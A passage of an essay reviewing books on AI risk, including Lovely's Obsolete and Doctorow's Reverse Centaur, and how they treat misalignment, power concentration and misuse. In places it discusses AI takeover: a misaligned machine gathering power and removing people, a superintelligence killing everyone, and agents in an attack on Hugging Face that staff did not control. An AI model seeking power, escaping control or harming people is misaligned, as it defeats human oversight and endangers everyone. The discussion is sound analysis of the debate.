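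It also shows how fear of AI can speed up its development. Founders started each new company because they thought the existing ones would be careless, and each company added another competitor. When Mounk asked whether our fate therefore depends only on how the technology naturally turns out, Mallaby called that too fatalistic. But anyone who proposes to make AI safe by building it more responsibly than competitors has to explain why the result would be different this time.

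### Lovely's case that the two dangers are one

In *Obsolete* (2026), Lovely argues that it is a false choice to see AI as either an existing harm or an existential threat. Jacobin's largely favourable review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), gives the fullest account of his reasoning. Lovely divides the debate into worriers, who expect AGI to be catastrophic, accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible, and critics such as Bender, who doubt that anyone can build it.

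These camps agree in unexpected ways. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists both think hypothetical disasters should not decide today's policy. Lovely notes that Musk sided with a large trade union against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen over the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Lovely calls himself a reformer. As Jacobin explains, reformers believe that present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes: companies race one another, a few people have most of the power, and hardly anyone can hold them to account. A company in a hurry may release a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, or a much more capable system before anyone can control it.

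Christian had already connected the two worries in 2020, but he treated them as a single research problem. Lovely's connection is political and suggests addressing them through laws more than research.

Lovely's theory explains well why companies skip precautions, but is weaker on why the precautions might not work. Suppose a single public laboratory, with no competitors and perfect accountability, set out to build a superintelligence. Lovely's reforms would probably make that laboratory safe if alignment is fairly easy. But if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the laboratory would still kill everyone, though it would take longer. So even a reader who accepts everything Lovely says about power still needs to know how hard the technical problem is.

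Lovely also describes a danger that doesn't depend on misaligned AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work". Lovely proposes thinking of AGI as a machine that produces labour itself, which he calls the Obsoleting Machine. A software engineer friend of the reviewer dreads hearing his colleagues ask "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" He doesn't mind getting the answer, but it bothers him that they no longer treat him as an authority.

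Workers have always had some power over companies, because companies depend on them and owners lose money when they strike. If machines can do the work, a strike costs the owner much less, and most people lose one of their main ways of influencing how society runs. They might then lose control of their future even if the machines obeyed their owners perfectly. Whether this counts as an existential risk depends on whether humanity has lost control when a few hundred humans still have it.

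Doctorow shares much of Lovely's anger at the industry but reaches the opposite conclusion about existential risk. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, explains that a centaur is a person assisted by technology, while a reverse centaur is a person whose employer makes them assist the machine. Doctorow thinks some people find AI useful because they chose how to use it, and others find it worse than useless because they had no choice. In Solove's summary, AI is a tool that people control, and talk of a monster breaking free hides who is responsible. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, reports that Doctorow is alert to the circular financing behind AI but not frightened of extinction.

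Doctorow's book came out on 23 June 2026, according to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a forum review by an admirer who rejects his cynicism about the safety movement. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI was responsible for the attack, as Doctorow's principle implies, but its staff did not control the agents during it, so identifying who is to blame for a system doesn't establish that anyone can control it.

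### Compared with the books of 2010 to 2022

Without page counts, the placement of risk in a book is the best guide to how much attention it gets. Boden left the singularity to the last chapter of her 2016 book, which Physics World's *An artificial threat* described as insightful. Hawkins gave existential risk one chapter in 2021. Barrat, Bostrom and Russell had each already written a whole book about the danger, but general guides now seem to give it more prominence. Walsh opens his 2025 history with the subject, and the chapter on existential threats is the longest in his 2026 book, though The Point called it the weakest. Summerfield still leaves extinction to the end. But readers now expect an author to say whether we are heading for an AI apocalypse, the question that opens *The Machine Who Knew Too Much*, Kavenna's review of his book.

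Accuracy about misalignment has improved less evenly. In the TLS, Mitchell includes the step she left out in 2019, that a machine might gather power and remove people who got in its way. But she describes the power as serving a "self-preservation instinct", which Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument does not require. Kaplan's 2024 guide still answers people who think that machines will spontaneously develop desires. Doctorow describes AI as a tool, and his description does not allow for a tool that pursues its task in a way nobody wanted.

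Some critics now address the right questions, which are more precise than whether a machine would hate us. Lawfare called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. A supporter of Bostrom could accept that these are the right questions to argue about. McKee also discussed the difference between alignment and control in a December 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined*.

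The reasons for dismissing the danger have also changed. In 2019, Mitchell, Marcus and Davis said that superhuman machines were too far off to worry about. None of the fifteen later verdicts relies mainly on that argument. Bender and Hanna make the stronger claim that the goal itself is largely hype. Kaplan and Walsh accept that machines have reached or will reach human-level intelligence, and dismiss the danger for other reasons.

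Before ChatGPT, writers who took the risk seriously mostly feared losing control of a machine. They also considered misuse. Russell's chapter on it opens with a warning, quoted by Dihal, about "the rapid rate of innovation in the malfeasance sector", but his main proposal was for machines that defer to us. McKee, Yudkowsky and Soares still focus on loss of control. Suleyman puts misuse first, and Hao, Lovely and Doctorow put concentrated power first, as Crawford had done in 2021. One likely reason for the change is that AI companies became rich and famous after 2022, so a writer in 2026 can name the likely owners of a superintelligence, whom a writer in 2014 had to imagine.

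### Do the authors' jobs predict their verdicts?

The four journalists in the table, counting Becker, reached four different verdicts, so being a journalist does not predict an author's view. The academic computer scientists look more uniform, because Walsh, Narayanan and Kapoor all put other harms first, but this partly reflects who happened to write a popular book. Including Bengio and Hinton would have made computer scientists look alarmed, but they made their case mostly in interviews and articles. Russell's book came out too early to count.

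The pattern is clearer for ties to AI companies. Suleyman and Kurzweil were working for such companies when their books appeared, and both books call the risk serious. Only three of the other thirteen do. This fits Bender and Hanna's view that frightening stories help to sell AI. Another possible explanation is that people who expect little of AI are unlikely to spend a career building it.

Or it could be luck. If someone shuffled the fifteen verdicts and dealt them out at random, the chance that both company employees would get a "serious" one is

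5/15 × 4/14 ≈ 9.5 per cent

or about one in ten. With several professions and several kinds of verdict to compare, a reader who looks for patterns will probably find at least one as striking as this. Moving Kurzweil to another category, which his optimism might justify, would remove it altogether.

An author's tie to a company may better predict which remedy the author prefers. Suleyman and Kurzweil think the danger is real but want to keep building, with precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and Lovely promises in the subtitle to explain how to stop the industry's race. None of those three was working for an AI company. Five people are too few to prove a link, but executives do have an incentive to stop short of calling for a halt, because it is easier to keep the job after admitting that the product is dangerous than after concluding that nobody should make it.
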